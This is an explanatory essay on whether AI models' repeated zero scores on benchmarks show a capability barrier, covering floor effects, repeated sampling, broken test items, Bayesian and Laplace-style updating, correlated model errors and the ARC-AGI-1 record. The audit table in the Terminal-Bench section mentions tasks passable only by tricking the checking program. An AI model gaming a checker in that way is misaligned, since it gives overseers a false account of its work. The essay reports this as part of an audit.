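# Persistent zero scores across AI model generations as evidence of a capability barrier

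## What a record of zeros is, and what it might show

AI companies test each new model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct answers. On some of these tasks, successive generations of models have scored zero, or so close to zero that lucky guesses could account for the few correct answers. Such a series of scores on the same task is a flat record. The best-known example is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which language models scored near zero from 2020 to 2024.

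Some people take a record of zeros as evidence of a barrier, meaning a cause that keeps a certain class of systems from succeeding however much their developers improve them in the usual way. Others reply that ability may be growing without yet raising the score, and that success could be one or two models away. Past results give this second view some support. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) observed in *Humanity's Last Exam* that models had recently gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on benchmarks within a short time. Some zeros support neither view, because the test question had no correct answer.

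The dispute bears on safety because developers sometimes defend releasing a model by arguing that it is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing (an inability argument). Such arguments appear in safety cases (structured written arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and much of the evidence for them is a record of tests the model failed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

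### How a benchmark arrives at zero

Usually a program, or another model acting as judge, marks each answer right or wrong, and the score is the share marked right. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) traces this practice to classical test theory, an early twentieth-century account in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. The paper also points out that plain averaging treats every question as equally informative.

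A zero can also be based on very few questions. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of 17 visual tasks, while three people averaged 96% over the whole set. But each task had only five items, so a model that could solve a fifth of such items would still score zero on a task about a third of the time. Chance is a less plausible explanation for all eleven zeros than for any one of them.

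A model generation is a new release by a developer, trained further or differently from the one before. The two main stages of training are pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, and post-training, in which the developer refines the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress used to come largely from bigger models and more pre-training, but since early 2025 it has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working at length before they answer. The models behind two neighbouring zeros may therefore differ a little or a great deal. They may also have been tested with different harnesses, the software that feeds a model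 observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

Some benchmarks start near zero because their makers select questions that current models fail. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, contributors first had to try each question on leading models, and a question went forward only if the models failed it. After more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers. GPT-4o then scored 2.7% on the finished exam, and o1, an early reasoning model, scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Any test built this way will start low, whether its questions are slightly too hard for current models or far too hard.

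The bottom of the scale hides differences as well. Statisticians speak of a floor effect when a test cannot separate people (or models) who all score at its lower limit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a plain example: GPT and GPT-2, two early language models of very unequal ability, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. They model a benchmark score as

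score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply the score climbs, and σ is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), that runs from 0 to 1. Squeezing capability into one number is a simplification, as they admit, but it makes the floor easy to see. Take α = 1. A model 8 units below the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 0.03%, and a model 5 units below has 0.7%. On a hundred questions the weaker one will almost always come out at zero, and the stronger one about half the time. The same gain of 3 units, made by a model that starts 3 units below, lifts the score from 5% to 50%. Latent ability is how close a system is to success (C − D in this notation), and it can rise a long way while the score does not move.

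On a long task with all-or-nothing marking, a model can improve substantially and still score zero. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, had reasoning models write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks is moved between three pegs. Ten disks need at least 1,023 moves, and one illegal move spoils the answer. A ten-disk solution is roughly 10,000 tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) calculates that if each token is right with probability 99.9%, and the model never corrects itself, an answer of 10,000 tokens is entirely right less than 0.005% of the time. At 99.99%, the figure is nearly 37%. An earlier improvement from 99% to 99.9% would also have cut the error rate tenfold, but the score would have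 stayed at zero.

### What can lie behind the zeros

Five explanations compete for a flat record, and several may be true of different items on the same benchmark.

A record of zeros may show a barrier, which is roughly how Shojaee and colleagues read their results. On four kinds of puzzle, accuracy fell to zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. Near that point the models began to write less working, though they were well below their output limit. The paper describes reasoning models as delaying the collapse and then meeting the same fundamental limitations as ordinary ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) states the idea exactly for a single model. Let π₀ be the share of problems on which the model's chance of success is exactly zero. As the number of attempts grows, the share of problems solved at least once rises towards 1 − π₀ but cannot exceed it.

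Latent ability may be rising towards the threshold while scores stay at zero, only because the benchmark does not measure improvement below that threshold. This is hard to test from the scores alone. Ho and colleagues suspect that their own method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since almost all the available scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where there is little to fit.

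A model with a record of zeros may still be able to succeed, but only rarely. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, a standard measure described in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026). With p = 1/200, a single attempt nearly always fails, and a run of 128 attempts has no successes slightly more than half the time. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) kept only problems that a model had failed 128 times out of 128, then drew 128 fresh answers to each. The model solved about 19% of them. Repeated attempts can help weaker models in particular. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 43 percentage points on a set of command-line tasks when it had 32 attempts at each instead of one.

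One remedy is to keep running attempts until the model succeeds. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) does this with a procedure called PassUntil, which stops after one or two successes and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. This works only if the model eventually succeeds, and no finite run of failures can distinguish a zero chance of success from a very small one. Readers of a published zero need to know at least the number of attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% without that number, or without a rounding rule, does not establish that there were no successes.

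A model may score zero on a test even though it has the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what a system does on a particular occasion. A model fresh from pre-training may be unable to answer a question in the required format, yet still give the right answer a higher probability than the other possible answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a related definition from philosophers, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On that definition, a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts lacks the capability, even though it faces no barrier. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Weak elicitation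 can produce zeros that stronger elicitation would remove.

Researchers dispute how much of the Hanoi collapse this explains. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy, though from few trials. Shojaee and colleagues responded to the suggestion that the models had simply run out of room by saying that the first wrong move came early, around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removes answer length as an explanation, and it still had trouble at around eight disks. The models seem to have been able to state the procedure but not to carry it out reliably move by move.

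Finally, test items may be broken or impossible. In River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, but the study had scored models as failing such cases. Shojaee and colleagues later limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and noted that accuracy had already collapsed for most of their models at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

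*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of such faults. It examined 639 candidate tasks for Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of computer work done through typed commands, and found 125 that no model had honestly passed.

| What the audit found | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's own solution passed and no other fault appeared | 78 |
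| The author's own solution failed | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half the failures | 8 |
| Passable only by tricking the checking program | 4 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

Models failed one task in all 33 trials, although its reference solution worked. On another, all 18 attempts crashed before any real work began. Both tasks appear as 0%. Even the 78 tasks are provisional, because the reference solution had run only once for 53 of them.

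A different audit, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), attributed only 4.7% of recorded failures to broken tasks, such as one that relied on a search engine that no longer existed. The two figures conflict less than they seem to. No model can legitimately pass a broken task, so broken tasks make up a growing share of unsolved tasks as models improve.

### A barrier to which systems?

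A barrier always belongs to a class of systems, and a claim that "AI cannot do this" is incomplete until someone names the class. The usual candidates form a ladder, in which each rung takes in the one before:

- this particular model;
- all models of this size, trained in this way;
- all models trained in this way, at any size;
- all models with this architecture (the basic design of the network), at any size and with any training;
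- all computer programs.

The puzzle with six pairs and a boat for three belongs on the top rung because it has no solution for any program to find. Most claims about barriers concern the middle of the ladder, and disputes often arise because people have different rungs in mind. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools from their tests to measure the model's own step-by-step reasoning, while the models Lawsen tested answered with a program. Both results can be correct, because a limit on systems that write out every move need not apply to systems that write code.

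Evidence can support a limited claim without supporting a stronger one. Suppose a developer releases six models, each ten times the size of the last, and trains them all to answer immediately, without written working. Each model attempts 500 multiplications of two twenty-digit numbers and gets none right. The answer key is correct, and the models multiply two-digit numbers easily. These zeros, across a hundred-thousandfold range of size, are good evidence that increasing model size alone does not lead to success within this range and with this training.

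A record of zeros can help show whether the differences between the models affected their scores, but not whether changing something they all had in common would. For example, none of the six models was trained to write out its working line by line. They would have scored zero whether or not the same architecture could succeed with that training, so their scores don't help answer that question. A seventh model of the same kind wouldn't help either, but a single model trained the new way might settle it.

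### Whether there is a barrier, and whether the next model will fail

Whether a barrier exists is a separate question from how likely the next generation is to succeed, though people often treat them as one. The hazard is the chance that the next generation succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. It can be low without a barrier and high with one.

If latent ability is rising slowly from far below the threshold, nothing blocks the models, but the next one will still fail, and the three after it may too. In the multiplication example, there might be a real barrier for models that answer at once, and the seventh model might still succeed because the developer had switched to training with written working. The barrier would still hold for models that answer without it. If an item is broken, every future model will fail it, whatever its ability, until somebody repairs it, and then a model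 may pass with no gain in ability. Where success is rare, whether the next model succeeds depends partly on how many attempts the testers allow.

A forecaster who predicts another zero for each new model will be right nearly every time over a long record of zeros, whether or not a barrier exists. Those correct predictions alone are weak evidence of a barrier.

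## How far repeated failure should shift belief, by probability theory

Another zero is stronger evidence of a barrier the more likely success would have been without one. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs using evidence, gives the size of the change. A forecaster starts with a prior for each hypothesis, which is its probability before the evidence. The forecaster then multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to add up to one.

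### Three explanations and four failures

Suppose a forecaster considers three hypotheses about a new benchmark and gives each a prior of one third. They differ in the hazard, the next generation's chance of success:

- barrier: the hazard is always 0;
- steady chance: the hazard is 0.3 for every generation;
- rising ability: the hazard is 0.02 for the first generation, then 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.70.

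Four generations then fail. If there is a barrier, this was certain to happen. With a steady chance its probability was 0.7⁴ = 0.240, and with rising ability it was 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.475. The equal priors cancel out, so belief in the barrier is now

1 / (1 + 0.240 + 0.475) = 0.58,

up from 0.33. For the chance that the fifth generation succeeds, the forecaster averages the three hazards, giving each the weight of its current probability: 0.58 × 0 + 0.14 × 0.3 + 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.24. Before the first test, the same average was (0 + 0.3 + 0.02)/3 = 0.11.

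| Failures so far | Barrier | Steady chance | Rising ability | Chance that the next generation succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% | 37% | 10% |
| 2 | 41% | 20% | 38% | 12% |
| 3 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 20% |
| 4 | 58% | 14% | 28% | 24% |
| 5 | 76% | 13% | 11% | 11% |

(The last row assumes that the hazard under rising ability stays at 0.70.)

Belief in the barrier and the chance of success next time can rise together because the barrier concerns every future generation, while the chance of success next time concerns only one. The failures have lowered the chance that some generation will eventually succeed from 67% to 42%. But of the two hypotheses that allow success, rising ability is now twice as probable as a steady chance, and if it is true, the fifth generation is very likely to succeed. If the fifth generation also fails, the chance of success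 for the sixth would fall back to 11%.

People find the pattern hard to see. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave 61 students two such puzzles. In one, a lost letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight equally likely drawers, and is otherwise somewhere else. After i empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − i)/(10 − i), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − i). By the time one drawer is left, the chance for the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, while the chance for the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%. Only 12 of the students got both directions right. The chance for the next drawer rises because the number of drawers is limited, so the same reasoning applies to a forecaster who thinks that success, if possible, must come within eight generations, but not to one who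 sets no limit.

Without the rising-ability hypothesis, failures can only lower the estimated chance of success next time. If the forecaster starts with 50% on the barrier and 50% on a steady chance, four failures cut that estimate from 15% to 6%. A sceptic might consider all three hypotheses but start with 80% on the barrier and 10% on each of the others. After four failures, the sceptic's belief in the barrier reaches 92%, yet the estimated chance of success next time still rises, from 3.2% to 4.6%. The original forecaster's estimate under all three hypotheses also rises, to five times the sceptic's.

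The hazards in this example are invented, and the result depends most on the 0.70. If it were below about 0.23, four failures would leave the chance of success lower than it was at the start.

If a forecaster gave a generation a chance H of succeeding, its failure multiplies the probability they assign to the barrier by 1/(1 − H). A failure the forecaster strongly expected therefore barely changes that probability. In the example, the first failure multiplies it by 1.12, and a fifth would multiply it by 1.31.

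### Laplace's rule and Davidson's version of it

Forecasters often have no list of hypotheses with a hazard for each, and want a rule that needs only the number of failures. Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied one in the early nineteenth century. It assumes that attempts are independent and share the same unknown chance of success, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 1/(n + 2), which is about 17% after four failures and under 5% after twenty.

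The chance of drawing a black ball falls although the urn never changes, because the observer's information does. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains that a long run of white balls is evidence against the urns with many black ones. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to go on lasting. Under Laplace's rule, a run of n failures has roughly an even chance of continuing for n more.

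Laplace's prior spreads belief evenly over all success rates, so it gives zero probability to a barrier, meaning a success rate of exactly zero. Under this prior, eventual success remains certain after any number of failures. The prior also gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, which is very optimistic.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to correct this optimism. The report estimates when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. If each year from 1956 counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20%. But the same rule would have put the chance of success within the first ten years of research at 91%. That figure also depends on the arbitrary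 length of a trial. It becomes 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

Davidson's more general formula is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v),

where E(p) is the expected chance of success on the next trial after n failures. The chance on the very first trial is 1/N, which the forecaster has to choose. The number v sets how fast failures lower the estimate, with smaller values lowering it faster. (Davidson calls v the number of "virtual successes", because it works as though the forecaster had already seen that many.) Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. For a benchmark whose first generation had a 10% chance, with v = 1, four failures bring the estimate down to 1/14, or about 7%.

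Davidson chose a central value of 300 for N by looking at comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. With v = 1, the 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020 lower the yearly chance by less than a fifth, from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI arriving soon. Anyone who puts the chance by 2036 well below 5% must have expected from the outset that the work would take hundreds or thousands of years. Davidson also allows for AGI being impossible, with a probability of 10% in the central case. With N = 300, the 64 failed years raise that probability only to about 12%.

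Davidson concedes that the formula assumes the same chance of success on every trial and ignores evidence about how close researchers are to AGI. He also concedes that its estimates for the few years after the report are too high, because AI systems at the time were visibly far from AGI. A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the report, objected more fundamentally that no clear-cut event counts as a "first trial", so the probability of success on it is meaningless and cannot determine the probabilities for later trials.

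Davidson responds to such worries by arguing that the trials need not be real. They are a way to produce a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and that distribution depends more on the choice of inputs than on the formula. As a check, Davidson built a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The chance of success per trial starts very low, climbs to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, this model agreed with the simple formula to within a factor of two. That gives some support for applying the formula to a record of 64 years, but much less for applying it to four or five AI model generations, which could all fall in the period when the chance is still climbing.

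For any fixed N and v, E(p) can only fall as failures accumulate. A forecaster who applies Laplace's or Davidson's rule to a flat record therefore rules out the rise from 11% to 24% before seeing any scores.

The definition of a trial matters for benchmarks too. When Davidson counted increases in computing power instead of years, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow fast. A model trained with a hundred times the computing power of its predecessor is a bigger trial than a minor update, but counting generations gives them equal weight.

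### Generations that fail for a shared reason

Draws from Laplace's urn have only the share of black balls in common, but successive AI models usually have the same basic architecture and much of the same training data. Testers also often run them with the same prompts, harness and scoring program. A fault in any of these can make every generation fail.

There is good evidence that models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two were wrong on the same question, they often chose the same wrong answer. Such matches were more common between models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size, and between more accurate models. The latest releases of one leading company are therefore a poor approximation to independent trials.

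In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to how often each pair of models failed together predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Chen infers that some common cause affects all the models and that pairwise figures do not capture it. Either a mistake in the answer key or a real capability barrier would have this effect. The size of the gap between the predicted and observed rates is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems.

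*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of AI systems as markers, measures how much information is lost when judges make the same errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. By a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than three. The formula applies to averaged votes and only roughly to a series of models, but at that correlation ten generations would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

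Models' errors can be highly correlated without a shared flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as causes. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome of each question is the same for all three models. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a misconception.

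When failures may share a cause, a run of zeros predicts the next result on the same kind of test more reliably, but is less informative about any test where that cause has changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test harness has a fault that makes every model fail, and that each generation otherwise has an independent 50% chance of success. After four failures, the probability that the harness is faulty is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5⁴) = 64%. The fifth generation then has an 18% chance of success in the same harness, but a 50% chance in a new one that works.

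### Easy and hard tasks in one pool

A forecaster with a short record on one task may look at how often models have solved other tasks that all earlier models failed. Across such a pool, the hazard (the chance that the next model solves a still-unsolved task) can fall over time even if it doesn't fall for any single task.

Suppose a pool has 100 unsolved tasks, and each new generation has a 50% chance of solving any one of the 50 easy tasks and a 5% chance of solving any one of the 50 hard ones. The first generation solves about 28% of the pool, the second solves 21% of what is left, the third 15% and the fourth 11%. The rate falls because the easy tasks tend to be solved first, even though each unsolved task's chance of being solved stays the same from one generation to the next. Of the 44 or so tasks that remain after the fourth generation, about 41 are hard.

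*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects many cases of this effect. Former prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each of them may settle down over time, or some may always have been likely to reoffend and did so early. The paper's oil example is closer to benchmarks. Over the preceding century, finding a given amount of oil had taken more and more drilling. The largest and easiest fields had been found first, so this could have happened even if geologists were getting better at finding oil.

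The same thing happens with repeated attempts by one model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied a family of small language models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt so far had failed shrank exponentially, as it should with a constant success rate. Averaged over all the problems, that chance shrank much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates came to dominate the average.

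The falling solve rate in such a pool is still a sound basis for a forecast. The fifth generation has only about an 8% chance of solving a task drawn at random from the 44 still unsolved. But the decline does not mean that the models are improving more slowly or that the tasks have become harder.

Rising rates are more informative, because a pool of constant hazards cannot produce them, so at least one hazard in the pool must be rising. But the pooled rate may mislead about when that hazard began to rise. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) proves that for one mixture of a constant and a rising hazard, the combined hazard always falls at first and eventually rises. Vaupel and Yashin also work through the reverse, in which 95% of a group has a steadily rising hazard and 5% is immune. The combined hazard climbs to about 6% and then falls towards zero, because eventually only the immune are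 left. An observer who saw only the later part might conclude that everyone had become safer.

### No success in n attempts

So far each generation has counted as one trial, but testers usually make many attempts with each model. A model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if a model never succeeds in n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

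After 100 failures in 100 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3%, using the approximation 3/n. This approximation is meant for n above 30. After five failures in five attempts, as on each of the visual tasks where GPT-5.5 scored zero, the exact bound is 45%.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract, notes that the rule needs independent attempts and a constant chance of success. Neither is safe to assume in AI testing. A hundred attempts at one problem bound the model's success rate on that problem, but one attempt at each of a hundred problems bounds only the average rate over problems of that kind. The model might still solve one in fifty of them every time. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when the model drew each answer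 separately. Links appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A hundred failures under one badly chosen prompt are therefore weaker evidence than a hundred independent failures.

The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. After a hundred failures, Laplace's rule puts the success rate at about 1%, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard way of assuming as little as possible, puts it at half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that priors that are supposed to be neutral conflict with one another, and that a cautious upper bound can do harm when used in further calculations. It says it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends that analysts state a prior that uses everything they know.

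On a dangerous task, an upper bound of 3% on the success rate may not be reassuring, since someone who can try 150 times at that rate has a 99% chance of at least one success. The bound also applies only to the model tested, so even a million failed attempts by one generation would put no bound on the success rate of the next.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

People often respond to a record of failure by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined this slogan using the Law of Likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever of two hypotheses made it more probable. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the observation favours that hypothesis.

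Sober's main example is a search for a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. If finding one would favour the view that the species share an ancestor, then failing to find one must favour, at least slightly, the view that they do not. This is because the chances of finding and not finding the fossil add up to one under each hypothesis, so if a common ancestor makes a find more probable, it makes a failed search less probable. The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false if taken literally. But fossils form and survive so rarely that a search would very probably fail under either hypothesis. The ratio of the two probabilities of failure is therefore close to one, and a failed search is hardly evidence at all.

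How strongly a zero score on a benchmark supports a capability barrier depends on the number of attempts. If the alternative hypothesis is that the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, five failures favour the barrier by a ratio of only 1.05, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail five times in a row 95% of the time. Five hundred failures favour the barrier by a ratio of about 150.

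When benchmark developers keep only the questions that current models fail, those models' zeros are no evidence of a barrier, because they would occur whether or not one existed. If the first of the four failures in the three-hypothesis example was selected this way, the forecaster should leave it out, which lowers belief in the barrier from 58% to 55%. The correction is small because rising ability made an early failure nearly certain anyway. It would be large for a record consisting mostly of models used to choose the questions.

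### When a longer record makes the next failure more likely

The arithmetic behind the three-hypothesis table gives a general answer. Let w be a hypothesis's current probability, h its hazard for the coming generation and h′ its hazard for the one after. The forecaster's chance of success for the coming generation is H, the sum of w × h over all the hypotheses. If that generation fails, each hypothesis gets a new probability w′ = w(1 − h)/(1 − H), and the new chance of success is the sum of w′ × h′. Subtracting H from this and rearranging gives

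change in H = G − V/(1 − H).

Here G is the average growth in hazard from one generation to the next, the sum of w′ × (h′ − h). V is the variance of the hazards, the sum of w × (h − H)², which measures how much the hypotheses' predictions for the coming generation differ.

In the example, the first failure gives G = 0.011 and V/(1 − H) = 0.021, so the chance of success drops by about one percentage point. The fourth failure gives G = 0.083 and V/(1 − H) = 0.044, so the chance rises by about four points.

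If no hypothesis has a rising hazard, G cannot be positive, and a longer record of failure cannot make success next time more likely. Laplace's urn, Davidson's formula and the pool of easy and hard tasks all meet this condition. However, the chance of success need not fall to zero. A forecaster who is certain that the hazard is at least 5% must give the next generation at least a 5% chance of success after any number of failures.

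A longer record of failure makes success more likely only if G exceeds V/(1 − H), which requires at least one hypothesis with a growing hazard. This happens most easily when all the hypotheses give the coming generation a low chance of success but some give the one after a much higher chance. Another failure then barely lowers the probability of the optimistic hypotheses, and the generation they favor is one step closer. Once that generation has also failed, those hypotheses lose probability quickly. In the example, a fifth failure gives G = 0 and V/(1 − H) = 0.12, which lowers the chance of success from 24% to 11%.

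Even if the chance of success is rising, a forecaster who doesn't know how fast may have to lower their estimate of it as failures accumulate. Ord considers hazards that grow as a power of time, such as its square, multiplied by an unknown constant between zero and some limit. Each of these hazards rises forever, but the forecaster's estimate of the hazard eventually falls because each failure shifts belief towards the slower-growing ones. If hazards grow as the square of time, the estimate falls as 3/t, where t is the time elapsed, compared with 1/t for constant hazards. The effect disappears if hazards grow exponentially. A forecaster who believes only that ability is rising at some unknown speed should therefore expect a long run of failures to continue for a good while. To expect success soon, the forecaster also needs a reason to think the threshold is near.

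The zeros determine how much weight each hypothesis loses, but they cannot show how fast the hazard is growing. Evidence for that has to come from a measure that still changes while the score stays at zero, such as partial credit or success on easier versions of the same task.

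## ARC-AGI-1: four years near zero, 2020 to 2024

From 2020 to mid-2024, OpenAI's language models scored between 0% and 5% on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024 a new OpenAI model scored 75.7%. Later results let us check the firm conclusions people drew from the earlier low scores.

### The puzzles

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced the benchmark in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. By this definition, a high score on a task that developers could train for in advance is a sign of skill but not necessarily of intelligence. Chollet therefore gave each puzzle its own rule so that nobody could prepare for it.

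Each puzzle usually has about three pairs of grids and a test grid. Every cell has one of ten colours. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to the test grid and draw the complete result. Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a number for each colour.

*ARC-AGI-1*, a page by ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that now runs the benchmark, shows an example puzzle on seven-by-seven grids. The first grid of each pair has several light-blue, three-cell L shapes, turned in various directions, on a black background. The second grid adds a dark-blue cell in the notch of each L. A person soon sees that each L is a two-by-two square with one cell missing, which the dark-blue cell fills. This requires treating touching cells as one object and ignoring its orientation. The solver then fills in all 49 cells of the answer.

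The puzzles assume only what young children know about objects, counting and simple shapes. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. On a public set, 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of ten online workers, which is a more generous measure than one person's score.

A solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. This all-or-nothing marking can hide progress, as it does on the Tower of Hanoi, and Chollet's 2019 paper listed it among the benchmark's weaknesses.

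### From GPT-3 to o3

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored near 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. These models answered without first writing out long reasoning.

GPT-3's 0% and GPT-4o's 5% come from different sets of puzzles. GPT-3 attempted the 400 public evaluation puzzles, while GPT-4o's 5% is for a "semi-private" set of 100 that ARC Prize introduced in mid-2024 to test commercial models. GPT-4o scored 9% on the public set, so scores on the same set rose from 0% to 9% over four years.

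The record also looks flatter if it includes only OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 14% on the semi-private set and 21% on the public one with the same direct prompt. Lucky guesses cannot explain such scores, because a guess would have to match an entire grid. The best models of this kind had stopped scoring near zero by the middle of 2024.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of its first reasoning models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that it scored 18% on the semi-private set, over three times GPT-4o's score. It solved only four more puzzles than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the public set, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 21%, but o1-preview took more than ten times as long.

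Three months later OpenAI gave ARC Prize a preview of a successor, o3, to test. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with six samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times the computing power. The token counts work out at roughly 56,000 per sample at both settings, so the extra computing power went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

OpenAI never sold the model, so its cost per puzzle depends on an assumed price. ARC Prize currently estimates $26 per puzzle at the lower setting and $4,560 at the higher one. In mid-2025, its estimate for the lower setting was $200. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

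OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained this model on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of its 400 puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say this set exists so that solvers can learn the format and basic concepts, so training on it broke no rule. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, and could not tell how much the training contributed to the score.

The o3 released to the public in April 2025 scored lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. By June the model had scored 60.8% at high effort, for about $0.50 per puzzle. OpenAI confirmed that this o3 was a different model, which had less computing power for each answer and had been tuned further for use in products. It was not trained directly on ARC puzzles, though its training data probably included some from the internet.

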